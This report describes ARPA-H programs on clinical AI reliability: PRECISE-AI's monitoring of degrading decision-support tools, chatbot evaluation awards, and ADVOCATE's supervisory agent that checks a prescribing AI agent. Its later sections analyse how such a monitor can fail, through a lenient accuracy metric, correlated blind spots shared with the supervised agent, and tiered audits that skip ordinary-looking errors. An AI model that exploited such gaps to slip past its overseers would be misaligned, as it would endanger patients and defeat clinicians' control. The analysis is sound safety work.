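# ARPA-H programs on the reliability and monitoring of clinical AI

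## Why clinical AI loses accuracy, and how ARPA-H funds work on it

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), part of the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), pays outside teams ("performers") to attempt medical projects that companies and traditional funders consider too risky or too early. An artificial intelligence (AI) model that did well in testing may become less accurate once clinicians rely on it, and nobody may notice. Some ARPA-H programs have worked on this problem in hospital software since 2024. *ARPA-H Initiatives at a Glance* (2026), a list from the medical research advocacy group Research!America, dates the first of these efforts, on medical chatbots, to April 2024. PRECISE-AI, which funds tools to detect and correct failing models, followed in August 2024. ADVOCATE, which pairs an AI agent for heart patients with a second AI that supervises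 it, began in January 2026. Hughes (2026) reported its funding that September in *ARPA-H to invest $62M to build agentic AI agent for heart care*.

### How a working model goes wrong

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed 1,016 AI-enabled medical devices by March 2025, according to *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how such systems lose accuracy. ARPA-H's work on failing models centers on the AI decision support tool (AI-DST), software that gives a recommendation to a clinician, who makes the final decision. Developers build the tool's model from the records of past patients with known outcomes, and the model applies the patterns in those records to new patients. Degradation is a fall in the tool's accuracy after it enters use. The most commonly suspected cause is data shift, a change from the training data in the patients, equipment, records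 or practice that supply the model's inputs.

A hypothetical tool for patients with pneumonia uses a chest scan, blood results and vital signs (the inputs, X) to estimate the chance that a patient will die within 30 days (the outcome, Y). It recommends intensive care when the estimate exceeds 20 percent. The model has learned how X and Y were related in its training data, and Guan and colleagues sort data shifts by which part of that relationship changes.

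If the hospital buys a new scanner, its images may have a different contrast, so that healthy lung no longer looks as it did in the training data. The patients are as ill as before, but the distribution of inputs, P(X), has changed. Statisticians call this covariate shift. A change in the patient population can have the same effect, for instance when a model trained mostly on elderly patients is used on much younger ones. In an outbreak of a deadlier infection, the share of patients who die, P(Y), rises, while those who die look much like those who died before. This is label shift, and it makes the tool's estimates too low.

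A new treatment practice is harder to spot. If doctors adopt a drug that saves half of the patients who would otherwise have died, the same scan and blood results now indicate half the risk of death. The link from inputs to outcome, P(Y|X), has changed (concept shift), and a monitor that tracked only the inputs would miss the change. New record software might store oxygen readings under another name, so that the tool receives a blank or a default value instead. Guan and colleagues class such missing inputs as data anomalies, which can cause sudden, severe errors in single cases, whereas data shift tends to reduce accuracy gradually.

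The drug example also shows why "accuracy" needs a definition. Once the drug is in use, the tool can still rank patients correctly from lowest to highest risk, which is called discrimination. But it has lost calibration, the match between estimated and actual risk. A patient whose true risk is 12 percent gets an estimate of 24 percent and a recommendation for intensive care. A hospital that tracked only discrimination would miss this error.

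Averages can also hide a loss of accuracy. For example, a tool might be right for 90 percent of 100 patients with kidney disease and 90 percent of 900 patients without it. If its accuracy among the kidney patients fell to 60 percent, its overall accuracy would fall only to 87 percent, which would not trigger an alarm set for a five-point drop. If accuracy among the other 900 rose to 93 percent over the same months, overall accuracy would be 89.7 percent, and the failure would barely show in the overall figure. For this reason, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that monitoring must identify the affected subgroups as well as the overall trend.

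That is easier to ask for than to do. The direct test compares a performance score on recent patients with the score from the original validation, and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a tolerance that someone has fixed in advance. Dolin and colleagues write it as a choice between two hypotheses,

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ  and  H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ,

where M₀ is performance before deployment, M₁ is performance after it and τ is the largest drop that clinicians would accept. Computing M₁ requires the correct answer for each recent patient, and in medicine that answer often arrives late, costs money to establish or never comes at all. Small subgroups make the shortage worse. A hospital can instead check whether the inputs or the model's outputs have drifted, which needs no correct answers, but drift alone does not prove harm. The tool may be flagging more patients because more patients are gravely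 ill.

### Decline over time, and poor transfer to a new hospital

The term "degradation" is used for two different failures. A model may get worse over time at the hospital where it is used, or it may perform poorly from the first day at a new hospital. Guan and colleagues illustrate the second failure with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A model trained where 10 percent of patients have sepsis may underestimate the risk at a hospital where 20 percent do. Testing the model on local patients before launch would catch this problem, but detecting decline over time requires repeated checks.

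The studies that Guan and colleagues summarize mostly concern decline over time. One of the larger ones used 1.83 million Maryland hospital discharge records from 2016 to 2018 to follow four models that predict at emergency admission whether a patient will die in the hospital. The models stayed useful for more than a year after training and then lost accuracy gradually over the two and a half years of the analysis. The study also found that ten-fold cross-validation, a standard test before release, predicted long-term reliability poorly. In this test, developers split one dataset into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth and rotate, so the test patients usually come from the same period as the training patients.

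Research on British heart surgery also found strong evidence of declining performance in five models built to predict surgical risk from 2012 to 2019 records. It traced the decline to changes in the data and in the importance of particular variables. A nine-year study of seven models for acute kidney injury is more useful for designing a monitor. Discrimination held steady while calibration deteriorated, because both the rate of kidney injury and its relationship to the predictors had changed.

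The Maryland and British findings come from running models on stored records, not from monitoring commercial products on hospital wards. They show that clinical prediction models can lose accuracy within a few years, but not how many of the roughly 1,000 devices on the FDA's list have lost accuracy in use or how many patients were harmed.

Researchers tested GPT-4, OpenAI's publicly available commercial language model, on the American College of Radiology's in-training examination. When they repeated the questions several months later, it chose a different answer 25.5 percent of the time. Data shift cannot explain the change because the questions were the same. Guan and colleagues report a suggestion that optimizing the model for other goals may have caused it. The new answers were not necessarily worse, and the test did not involve patient care, but the result matters for any plan to repair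 models automatically because an update can itself do damage. Retraining on new patients can erase what a model had learned about rare conditions or small patient groups, a failure called catastrophic forgetting.

### What monitoring takes place now

ARPA-H justified its first large program in this area by stating on its *PRECISE-AI* page that "no current clinical AI models receive regular testing during clinical use", and that degradation is detected mainly through the intuition of the physician using the model. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, repeated the statement when the program launched and attributed it to the agency. ARPA-H cites no survey to support this sweeping statement.

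More recent evidence suggests that regular testing was uncommon when PRECISE-AI began, but it doesn't support ARPA-H's claim that there was none. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9 percent of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They describe existing checks as manual and sporadic, with clinicians typically looking at average performance, so some checking did take place. The 9 percent figure is an imperfect measure of testing because a maker may not carry out its plan, and a hospital may test a tool whose maker has no plan. Neither source includes a count of the testing hospitals actually do.

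### The agency

Congress approved the creation of ARPA-H in 2022, at the urging of President Joe Biden. It was modeled on the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk technology for the Pentagon. The American Association of Immunologists describes ARPA-H as operating independently while technically housed within the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research. ARPA-H's *Operating Plan for FY 2026* (2026) instead places it under the Office of the HHS Secretary, and the agency's director reports directly to the Secretary.

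That director is Alicia Jackson. According to ARPA-H's *Alicia Jackson* page, she took office on October 20, 2025, after founding a women's health company and, before that, serving as deputy director of DARPA's Biological Technologies Office. FABBS's *New Leadership of ARPA-H and ONR* (2025) reports that the Trump administration fired the first director, Renee Wegrzyn, in February 2025, and that Jason Roos ran the agency in the interim.

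Money has been steadier than leadership. ARPA-H's *Congressional Justification for Appropriations Committees* (2026) gives the history, here in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | President's request | House | Senate | Final appropriation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6,500 | 3,000 | 2,400 | 1,000 |
| 2023 | 5,000 | 2,750 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 2024 | 2,500 | 500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 2025 | 1,500 | 500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
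| 2026 | 945 | 945 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 2027 | 945 | – | – | – |

The latest full-year appropriation is therefore $1.5 billion. The White House has asked for a 37 percent cut for fiscal year 2027, the same figure that Congress declined to adopt a year earlier. Full-year funding for 2027 is still undecided as of early December 2026. A stopgap law holds federal spending at 2026 levels through December 11 (NCUIH, *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December*, 2026). *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that another stopgap was the most likely next step.

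### How a program runs

A program starts with a program manager, a technical specialist whom ARPA-H appoints for three to six years. The manager chooses a health problem and defends the idea by answering the Heilmeier Questions, a checklist that a DARPA director devised in the 1970s. The manager also sets the numerical targets that ARPA-H later uses to decide who keeps their funding. The agency then publishes an Innovative Solutions Opening (ISO), which states the program's goals and targets and invites proposals. An ISO usually divides the work into technical areas (TAs), numbered parts with their own tasks and performers. Each program numbers its TAs separately, so TA1 in one program is unrelated to TA1 in another.

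ARPA-H can sign what federal law calls "other transactions" with the winning teams. Its officers negotiate the terms of these agreements case by case and can tie payment to milestones. The agency presents other transactions as a way to move fast and attract companies that do not normally work for the government.

The work proceeds in phases. PRECISE-AI, for example, allots two years to prototypes and two to testing in real clinical settings. At the end of a phase, the agency decides which performers continue, a step called down-selection. Because a team's funding may depend on reaching a target, its own report that it has done so is weak evidence. Programs can therefore include independent verification and validation (IV&V), in which a separate body chosen by the government tests the performers' results. The targets in an ISO are the agency's goals, so evidence of what a performer has achieved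 must come from results, preferably ones that an IV&V team has confirmed.

ARPA-H says that it ends failing projects quickly. Research!America lists one whole ARPA-H program, INDEX, as canceled. INDEX was to build an exchange for the medical images that developers need to train AI. The agency's record on speed is mixed. In fiscal year 2025 it had 27 program managers against a target of 50, and it committed 6.9 percent of its money within the first year of the appropriation against a target of 60 percent. ARPA-H has three years to use each appropriation, but the gap is hard to reconcile with the rapid contracting it advertises.

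Much of ARPA-H's spending on AI goes to developing new tools rather than checking those already in use. RAPID assembles patient data and builds AI to diagnose rare diseases sooner, and ARPA-H has promised it up to $98.5 million over four and a half years. CATALYST develops computer models to predict whether a new drug will be safe and effective in people. ARPA-H made awards under that program in September 2025.

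## PRECISE-AI: detecting and correcting failing models, 2024 to 2026

ARPA-H launched PRECISE-AI on August 29, 2024, with Berkman Sahiner as program manager. The program aims to develop software that monitors an AI decision support tool (AI-DST) in everyday use, detects when its performance degrades, finds the cause and corrects the model. ARPA-H said in its launch announcement that clinicians, the tool's developer, hospital administrators and regulators should receive a notice when this happens.

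The acronym PRECISE-AI comes from the title of ARPA-H's formal notice, *Performance and Reliability Evaluation for Continuous modIfications and uSEability of AI (PRECISE-AI)* (2024). Interested teams could attend a Proposers' Day on October 17, 2024, and had until November 7 to submit a short "solution summary", which ARPA-H required before it would accept a full proposal. Full proposals were due on January 15, 2025. In its *PRECISE-AI Frequently Asked Questions*, ARPA-H asked applicants to assume a start date of July 1, 2025. By January 2026, ARPA-H's program page listed Gina Kost instead of Sahiner.

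Applicants could bring a commercial AI-DST or one still in research. The tool did not need FDA authorization, but sound studies had to have already established its performance, because measuring a decline requires a baseline. Building new AI-DSTs was outside the scope of the monitoring work.

### Getting the correct answers (TA1)

TA1 performers write software that extracts a best estimate of the correct answer, called the surrogate ground truth, from a patient's later records. If the AI-DST marks suspicious spots on a scan, the software might look for the pathologist's report on the biopsy. ARPA-H also accepts computational pathology, in which a program analyzes the tissue image. One AI tool may then be checked against the output of another, which can also contain errors.

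Solicitation extracts in OrangeSlices AI's *ARPA-H Solicitation* limit the program to AI-DSTs whose diagnosis or prediction a later test or clinical action confirms. A tool that recommends one of two reasonable drugs would be hard to check this way, because the record shows only how the patient did on the drug the doctor chose. ARPA-H also prefers confirmation that comes soon after the tool's inputs. These two conditions favor tools that are relatively easy to monitor.

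*RAISE* (2023), a proposal for the safe use of AI in radiology that predates PRECISE-AI, recommended comparing a tool's output with later diagnoses and outcomes in the health record, or having clinicians review cases by hand. PRECISE-AI aims to automate the comparison and make it work for several tools at several hospitals.

### How long detection takes (TA2.1)

TA2 has three parts, and the first, TA2.1, covers continuous detection. Each TA2 performer defines degradation for its own tools and chooses the period over which to measure it because, according to ARPA-H, surrogate ground truth takes longer to establish for some conditions than for others. That is sensible, but it will make results from different performers hard to compare and leaves room for a lenient definition. Poor performance in a particular group of patients is also in scope, even if that group's share of patients has not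 changed.

One of the program's measures is "time-to-correct alarm", the time from the data shift that causes degradation to its detection. "Correct" describes the alarm, so the measure does not include the time needed to repair the model. Calculating it requires knowing when the shift happened, which is easy if a hospital replaced a scanner on a known day but much harder if its patients gradually got older. Simulations avoid this problem because researchers choose the date of the shift, and ARPA-H wants performers to use them alongside real data.

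The following illustration, with invented numbers, shows why the delay can be long. A breast cancer screening tool has a sensitivity of 90 percent, meaning that it flags 90 percent of cancers. After some clinics install new scanners, its sensitivity falls to 80 percent. The designers of the monitor accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop of this size. A standard approximation gives the number of confirmed cancers they need:

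n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal distribution that correspond to the designers' choices of 5 percent and 80 percent. Only patients with cancer count toward the 69, because sensitivity is the share of cancers that the tool flags. If 5 in every 1,000 exams find a cancer, the monitor needs about 13,800 exams. Clinics that together perform 2,300 exams a month would take six months to reach that number, and would then have to wait for the last biopsy results. Over those six months the tool would flag about 55 of the 69 cancers instead of 62. Radiologists make the final decision, so they might still find some of the seven additional cancers the tool missed.

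Smaller problems take much longer to find. Detecting a drop in sensitivity from 90 to 85 percent with the same error rates would take the clinics about 253 cancers, or 22 months of exams. If sensitivity fell to 80 percent only in a group that made up a tenth of patients and had the same cancer rate as the rest, collecting 69 cancers from that group would take five years.

Pooling data from more clinics shortens the wait, but a fault at one clinic then has less effect on the overall figure. The designers could also run the test more often, but if they ran it every month on new patients, a tool that had not changed would have a 46 percent chance of setting off at least one false alarm within a year. Changes in the scans can give an earlier but less conclusive warning. ARPA-H does not require real-time detection or correction, which is realistic given these numbers.

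### When the labels are wrong

The calculation above assumes that every confirmed cancer is real, but surrogate ground truth will contain mistakes. For example, the software might record a diagnosis of cancer when a note says that a doctor ordered a biopsy "to rule out cancer."

Suppose that 5 percent of the patients whom the software labels as having cancer are actually healthy, and that the screening tool flags 10 percent of healthy patients. If the tool's true sensitivity is still 90 percent, and the labeling mistakes are unrelated to the tool's own, the monitor will measure

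0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86.

The tool has not changed, but its sensitivity appears to have fallen by four percentage points. If 12.5 percent of the positive labels were wrong, the measured sensitivity would be 80 percent, the same as after the real failure in the earlier example.

A steady rate of labeling errors distorts the comparison less if the same software also labeled the baseline data, because the errors lower both performance figures. A false drop appears when a team compares a figure based on surrogate labels with a baseline based on expert labels, or when the error rate rises. A change to a hospital's record system could raise the error rate, so a data shift can make the labels less accurate as well as the model.

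Missing labels have the opposite effect and can hide a real decline. Doctors are more likely to order a biopsy when the tool has flagged a scan. Suppose the tool's sensitivity has fallen from 90 to 80 percent. Among 100 patients with cancer, it flags 80, and all 80 have biopsies. Doctors find only 10 of the other 20 cancers during the monitoring period. The records then show that the tool flagged 80 of 90 cancers, so its measured sensitivity is 89 percent and almost none of the decline is visible. *RAISE* warns of a related problem, feedback loops between an AI tool's recommendations and patients' outcomes.

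Performers therefore need to check the labels too. One of the program's metrics is agreement between surrogate and manual ground truth, and ARPA-H allows performers to label data by hand. *RAISE* recommends that clinical experts make a blinded assessment of recent cases to measure how far performance has fallen. For the screening tool, these cases should include patients whom the tool did not flag. Even then, experts cannot label a cancer that does not yet show on any scan or test.

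### Finding the cause and correcting the model (TA2.2 and TA2.3)

TA2.2 covers tools that look for the cause of a decline. In the screening example, such a tool might sort the 69 cancers by scanner. If the model flagged 41 of 46 cancers on the old scanners (89 percent) and 14 of 23 on the new ones (61 percent), the new scanners would look like the cause. But 23 cancers is a small sample, and a tool that compares dozens of scanners, clinics and age groups will find some large gaps by chance. Performers also have to consider causes outside the model. ARPA-H includes differences between hospitals caused by human errors in data entry as part of the problem.

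The right repair depends on what caused the failure. If new record software has renamed a field, the hospital should fix the data feed rather than change the model. New scanners may require adjusting the images or retraining the model, while a better treatment may require only lowering the model's risk estimates.

TA2.3 covers the corrections. ARPA-H's program page describes tools that correct degradation "without the need for human oversight", but it also says TA2 will "suggest or make" corrections, so some of the software may only recommend a repair. ARPA-H discusses one cautious option, a partial update, which changes the model only when certain conditions hold. A developer might install a retrained screening model only if it did better on images from the new scanners and no worse on the others. For a tool on the market, the FDA must also have authorized the type of change in advance through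 a predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

The small number of cases also makes it hard to retrain a model and test it fairly. The test needs patients who were not in the training data, so the 23 cancers from the new scanners would have to be split between training and testing. A developer could add cases from other hospitals with the same scanner, which is one practical reason for performers to share data.

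### Telling clinicians how far to trust the model (TA3)

Clinicians may keep using a tool while its developer investigates. TA3 performers develop ways to measure the model's uncertainty and communicate it. Two scans might each get an estimated cancer risk of 3 percent, although one resembles thousands of training images and the other comes from a scanner absent from the training data. A radiologist who sees only "3 percent" cannot tell which estimate is less reliable. Performers may choose different methods for different tools, but ARPA-H expects them to communicate with clinical staff in near real time. Its December 2024 solicitation notice also mentions two-way communication, so that clinicians can respond to the tool.

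ARPA-H requires field studies that measure how well clinicians perform with the AI tool, which is a better test than the model's accuracy alone. A warning has little value if radiologists ignore it and can do harm if it leads them to dismiss a correct result. The studies do not have to be randomized, so if radiologists found more cancers after a hospital introduced the warnings, an unrelated change such as extra staff might explain part of the improvement. Educating clinicians is outside the scope of TA3, so the displays will need to make sense to people without training from the program.

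### Shared data, outside checks and scale

TA4 provides the infrastructure for sharing data across performers and medical institutions, as well as most of the cloud computing. ARPA-H supplies no training or test data. TA1 performers must get access to records from hospitals or other clinical sites and share their surrogate ground truth with the TA2 and TA3 performers. They do not have to share all of the AI tools' inputs, although the agency notes that some may be necessary.

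The proposal rules reflect how much the detection work depends on the labels. ARPA-H offered several clinical tracks and an "other" category, which included MRI and dermatology. Applicants in the "other" category had to take on both TA1 and TA2 or neither, presumably because there might be no other team producing suitable labels.

TA5 covers the program's independent verification and validation (IV&V). ARPA-H barred any organization selected for TA5 from winning work in another technical area, so that no performer checks its own results.

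A use case in PRECISE-AI is essentially one AI-DST applied to one clinical task. In Phase I, each performer works on two use cases and validates each at three clinical sites. Phase II adds two more use cases and requires five sites per use case. These numbers apply to each performer, so teams cannot divide them up. For Phase III, ARPA-H expects to keep only some performers, who would form new teams that together cover TA1 to TA3 and submit new proposals. The number of use cases stays at four, and the main new task is to combine the separate tools into one suite.

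The program counts two hospitals in the same health system as separate sites, and does the same for two of the system's outpatient clinics. A team could therefore complete Phase I within a single system whose hospitals use the same record software and similar treatment rules. Success there would be weaker evidence than success at three unrelated hospitals, because differences in records and practice are a large part of what the tools must handle. ARPA-H says it prefers labeling methods that work across different health centers but does not require them.

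### Money, performers and present status

ARPA-H asked applicants to budget for three years, covering Phases I and II. When the program launched, MedTech Dive described it as lasting four years, which would leave about a year for Phase III. Assuming a mid-2025 start, Phase II would end in mid-2028 and the whole program in mid-2029. The agency expected to make several awards, depending on proposal quality and available funds, and said it might fund only part of a proposal.

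ARPA-H's launch announcement, program page and guidance for applicants give no total budget and name no winning team. The agency may still have made awards. The launch announcement and the solicitation notices date from 2024, before it had chosen any teams, and describe what it wanted teams to build.

Research!America listed PRECISE-AI among ARPA-H's active programs in June 2026. The same list included BRAINS, a brain repair effort that had started on June 2, so "active" does not mean that teams were already at work. ARPA-H's public directory, *Awards*, does not show whether PRECISE-AI teams had started work either, because its six newest entries in October 2026 all belonged to BIOGAMI, a program on misfolded proteins.

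ARPA-H has been more open about some later programs, such as CATALYST, the drug safety program it launched five weeks after PRECISE-AI. A public ARPA-H page names the CATALYST teams, one of which is led by the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory and includes Yale University. The lack of a similar announcement for PRECISE-AI might mean that the awards came late, that the agency scaled the program back, or that it did not publicize the awards.

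ARPA-H's *PRECISE-AI Teaming Profiles*, which helped prospective applicants find partners, lists organizations that expressed interest in the program. They include the University of Florida, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center in Chicago, a Los Angeles company that works on decoding brain activity, and a Turkish university with a background in autonomous robots. ARPA-H states that it did not evaluate or endorse the organizations on the list, so a profile is not evidence of an award.

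If the program produces working tools, hospitals outside it may be able to use them. In its solicitation notice, ARPA-H promised an open-source repository of software for maintaining AI-DSTs. In its guidance for applicants, however, the agency allows performers to keep parts of their solutions private, though it wants the non-commercial software they develop to be open-source or to come with unlimited government rights. A hospital might therefore get the detection software for free but have to buy the component that corrects the model.

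## From testing medical chatbots to supervising an AI agent, 2024 to 2026

PRECISE-AI covers software that advises clinicians. ARPA-H has also funded work on AI that deals with patients directly, starting with separate awards for evaluating medical chatbots. ADVOCATE followed in January 2026, with a patient-facing agent that is meant to change heart patients' prescriptions.

### Four individual awards

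A chatbot's answer is harder to score than a mark on a scan. Every sentence may be true, and the answer may still omit a warning the patient needed. Clinicians can grade answers by hand, but they can't grade thousands of conversations a day.

Raytheon BBN Technologies is to receive up to $6.4 million for MEDIC, a project to automate most of this grading, according to ARPA-H's *Project Awardees*. The team asks medical staff, caregivers and patients what they want from a chatbot and what worries them, and bases its metrics on their answers. "Machine evaluators" then score the chatbot with little human supervision. The first topics are early and mid-pregnancy and the mental health of young adults.

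Vanderbilt University Medical Center's V-CARES (up to $7.3 million) checks chatbot answers about depression and anxiety for made-up statements (hallucinations), omissions, and conflicts with the user's values. Stanford University's project (up to $4.8 million) concerns chatbots that explain imaging results or hospital discharge instructions. One of its leaders, Roxana Daneshjou, told Stanford Medicine (2024) that the team would work on prompt engineering as well as automatic evaluation, so the project aims to improve the answers as well as grade them.

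The University of Pennsylvania's award (up to $7 million) funds work on decision support rather than chatbots. Its researchers want to explain an AI system's recommendations to clinicians and to establish worst-case safety guarantees, which concern the most harmful output a system could give rather than its average performance. Their test cases include predicting cardiac arrest in hospital patients and predicting how breast cancer will respond to chemotherapy.

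ARPA-H's descriptions of the four projects list goals and spending ceilings but no results. They don't show how closely an automatic grader agrees with clinicians. That agreement matters even more in ADVOCATE, where one AI system has to judge another before a patient gets a drug.

### The three parts of ADVOCATE

Haider Warraich, a practicing cardiologist, manages the program. It targets heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly to meet the body's needs. Clinicians treat the condition with four classes of drugs, which they introduce and increase over months while checking kidney function, blood pressure and other values. Few patients get that much attention. Atman Health, one of the companies ARPA-H later chose, says that only about 1 percent of eligible patients in major registries were on target doses of at least three of the four classes (Hodson, 2026, *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H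 Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care*).

ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) divides the work into three technical areas. The first, TA1, is the patient-facing agent. A clinician "prescribes" it to a patient, and it follows that patient between visits through health records, wearable devices and conversation. It can answer questions, move appointments and coach the patient on diet and exercise. It can also issue and change prescriptions within limits the healthcare organization sets.

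TA2 is the supervisory agent, a separate AI system that checks the patient-facing agent and sends doubtful cases to a clinician. It has to judge individual actions within seconds, whereas a PRECISE-AI monitor may need months of data to detect a fall in average performance. The supervisory agent also watches for declines in the patient-facing agent's reasoning and can switch that agent to a safe mode. ARPA-H wants a "disease-agnostic" supervisor, able to oversee an agent for diabetes as well as one for heart failure, and strongly prefers that it be open source.

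In TA3, health systems supply records and clinicians for development, connect both agents to their own software, and then run trials in which they randomly assign their patients to receive either the agents or usual care.

The original plan also included heart attack survivors. ARPA-H removed them from TA1 in a February 2026 amendment, according to *ARPA-H's ADVOCATE Program* (Apadula), a consultancy's summary for applicants. The amendment also made a high degree of automation a primary criterion for choosing TA1 and TA2 teams.

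### From a patient's message to a new prescription

In a hypothetical case, a woman with heart failure writes one evening that climbing the stairs leaves her short of breath again. The patient-facing agent asks about chest pain and other signs of an emergency, which would require a human at once, and finds none. It retrieves her health record and readings from her scale and blood pressure cuff, then proposes increasing her daily dose of spironolactone from 25 to 50 milligrams. The drug can raise potassium in the blood to a dangerous level.

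The supervisory agent examines the patient's message and the proposal before anything reaches the pharmacy. ARPA-H wants it to assess the accuracy of the proposal, the urgency of the patient's condition, the uncertainty in the other agent's reasoning, and the risk of acting or of doing nothing. The dose is normal, but the patient's last potassium result is four months old, so the supervisory agent refers the case to a clinician with a short summary. The clinician orders a blood test, finds that her potassium is already high, and leaves the dose unchanged. Developers can use that decision to train both agents.

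If a test from the previous week had shown normal potassium and kidney function, the supervisory agent could have let the change go ahead, and the patient would have received a new prescription that no clinician had read. ARPA-H intends this outcome, since its stated goal for TA2 is to move past having clinicians approve a model's output before anyone acts on it.

ARPA-H expects TA3 performers to require clinician approval in high-risk scenarios, so a hospital could still insist that a doctor sign off on every increase in spironolactone. The system saves less time as more decisions need a doctor's approval.

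### The teams

ARPA-H named the winners on September 9, 2026. Three companies are building competing versions of the patient-facing agent, and in two of them the language model does not make the final treatment decision. In Atman Health's design, the language model reads records and talks with the patient by telephone or chat, and a rules engine with more than 9,000 explicit clinical criteria makes the decision. Hodson quotes Rahul Deo, the company's chief medical officer, as saying that a physician needs to be able to ask what the system checked and why. Updoc's agent also uses a language model to talk with patients, but a rules system built by clinicians checks each proposed action against approved protocols.

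Fixed rules make a decision repeatable and open to inspection, but they do not protect against bad input. If Atman's language model misread a potassium level of 5.4 as 4.4, the engine would correctly apply its rules to the wrong number.

The third company, Tempus AI, is extending its existing patient health app, Olivia, with continuous monitoring and a deeper analysis when a patient's condition changes. It also plans a prospective study at several centers (Tempus, 2026).

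Stanford University is the only TA2 performer. Its supervisor will work in three stages that use progressively more computing power: a filter for unusual outputs, a check against rules, and an auditing agent that researches the case in depth and gives a reason for its verdict on each claim. This order could keep costs and delays down if most actions need only the early stages. But if the auditor reviews only actions that an earlier stage has flagged, an error that looks ordinary may never get a full audit. ARPA-H's short description does not include the conditions for moving a case to the next stage.

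Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will run the trials. Duke leads a consortium of rural clinics and five health systems with large rural populations, according to Duke University School of Medicine's *DCRI to Lead National Consortium to Advance Safe, Scalable AI*. The consortium will test the agents on two brands of health record software. Kaiser plans a randomized trial of about 2,500 patients at up to 21 medical centers in Northern California. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (JHU/APL) will carry out the program's independent verification and validation (IV&V).

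### Money and schedule

ARPA-H has committed up to $33.7 million in the first year of a $62.7 million program. Its announcement does not divide the total among the teams, but three of them have published their maximum awards. Kaiser Permanente will receive up to $16 million over three years, Tempus up to $9.5 million, and Updoc up to $9.2 million (Pennic, 2026, *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M*). If all three maximums count toward the program total, about $28 million remains for Atman, Stanford, Duke and any other costs.

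The ISO sets out a 39-month program, with 12 months for Phase 1A, 12 for Phase 1B and 15 for Phase 2. ARPA-H's award announcement calls it a four-year program, perhaps only because the schedule runs three months into a fourth year. Pennic and Hodson both still gave 39 months in September.

If work began that month, JHU/APL's first study would start around June 2027 and its second a year later. Each should take two months and will help ARPA-H decide which teams continue. Phase 2, which includes the randomized trials, would run from September 2028 to December 2029. As of December 2026, the program is about three months old and its first independent test is half a year away.

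### The targets, and what 95 percent could mean

By the end of Phase 1A, ARPA-H wants the patient-facing agent to be no worse than cardiologists at diagnosis, treatment, empathy and reasoning on synthetic data. In Phase 1B it has to match them with simulated patients. The main numerical targets are:

| Measure | Phase 1A | Phase 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-facing agent: serious error rate | below 5% | below 3% |
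| Patient-facing agent: appropriate actions | above 85% | above 95% |
| Patient-facing agent: appropriate triage | above 85% | above 95% |
| Supervisory agent: judging the other agent's accuracy | above 85% | above 95% |
| Supervisory agent: judging uncertainty | above 85% | above 95% |
| Supervisory agent: judging urgency and risk | above 90% | above 97% |
| Response time, each agent | under 3 seconds | under 1 second |

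These are the January figures. ARPA-H amended some sections in February, but the targets are not among those listed in *Agentic AI-EnableD CardioVascular CAre TransfOrmation (ADVOCATE) Innovative Solutions Opening (ISO)*, BidPulsar's copy of the federal contract notice.

The table in the ISO does not define a serious error or give a denominator for the rate, and the denominator greatly affects the risk to each patient. If 3 percent of actions were serious errors and the agent took 20 actions for a patient in a year, that patient would have a 46 percent chance of at least one serious error (1 − 0.97²⁰), assuming that the errors were independent and nobody stopped them. The risk therefore also depends heavily on how many errors the supervisor stops.

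Suppose that the patient-facing agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 30 are serious errors. The supervisory agent has a sensitivity of 95 percent, so it stops 95 percent of the errors, and a specificity of 95 percent, so it lets through 95 percent of the sound actions:

- errors caught: 0.95 × 30 = 28.5
- errors missed: 30 − 28.5 = 1.5
- false alarms: 0.05 × 970 = 48.5
- share of referrals that are unnecessary: 48.5 / (28.5 + 48.5) ≈ 63%

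Clinicians would review 77 actions instead of 1,000. If each review took three minutes, the work would take just under four hours instead of 50. If they also recognized every error in those 77 cases, 1.5 serious errors would reach patients instead of 30. It is less certain that they would recognize every error, because a clinician who finds that nearly two out of three referrals are unnecessary may begin to approve them without reading closely.

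With Phase 1A figures of 50 errors, 85 percent sensitivity and 85 percent specificity, the supervisor would miss 7.5 errors and make 185 referrals, 77 percent of them unnecessary.

However, the ISO's targets call for an "ability to ascertain accuracy" above 95 percent without specifying sensitivity or specificity. That could mean the share of all actions that the supervisor classifies correctly. If so, a supervisor that approved all of the 1,000 actions would classify about 970 correctly and pass with a score of 97 percent, without stopping a single error. A useful score would report missed errors and false alarms separately. JHU/APL can make this change, since its role includes refining the metrics and testing the agents on edge cases.

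### Can the supervisor replace routine review?

The argument for trying is that many patients now get little specialist care. Nearly half of U.S. counties have no cardiologist. An agent can save time by gathering data and talking to patients, but if a clinician must approve every dose change, the number of available clinicians still limits how many patients it can help. Without the agent, someone whose doses nobody has adjusted in a year may continue to get no adjustment. Human review can also miss errors, since a doctor who approves 970 sound proposals may not look closely at the other 30.

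Soon after the launch, John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told BenefitsPRO (2026) that autonomous heart care "without clear physician oversight raises serious concerns about patient safety". The American Heart Association supported the program and has since joined Duke's consortium.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the two agents will make the same mistakes. In the example above, the supervisor catches 95 percent of errors of every kind. But if 10 of the 30 errors come from a misunderstanding that both agents share, the supervisor could miss all 10. If it still catches 19 of the other 20, a total of 11 errors get through instead of 1.5.

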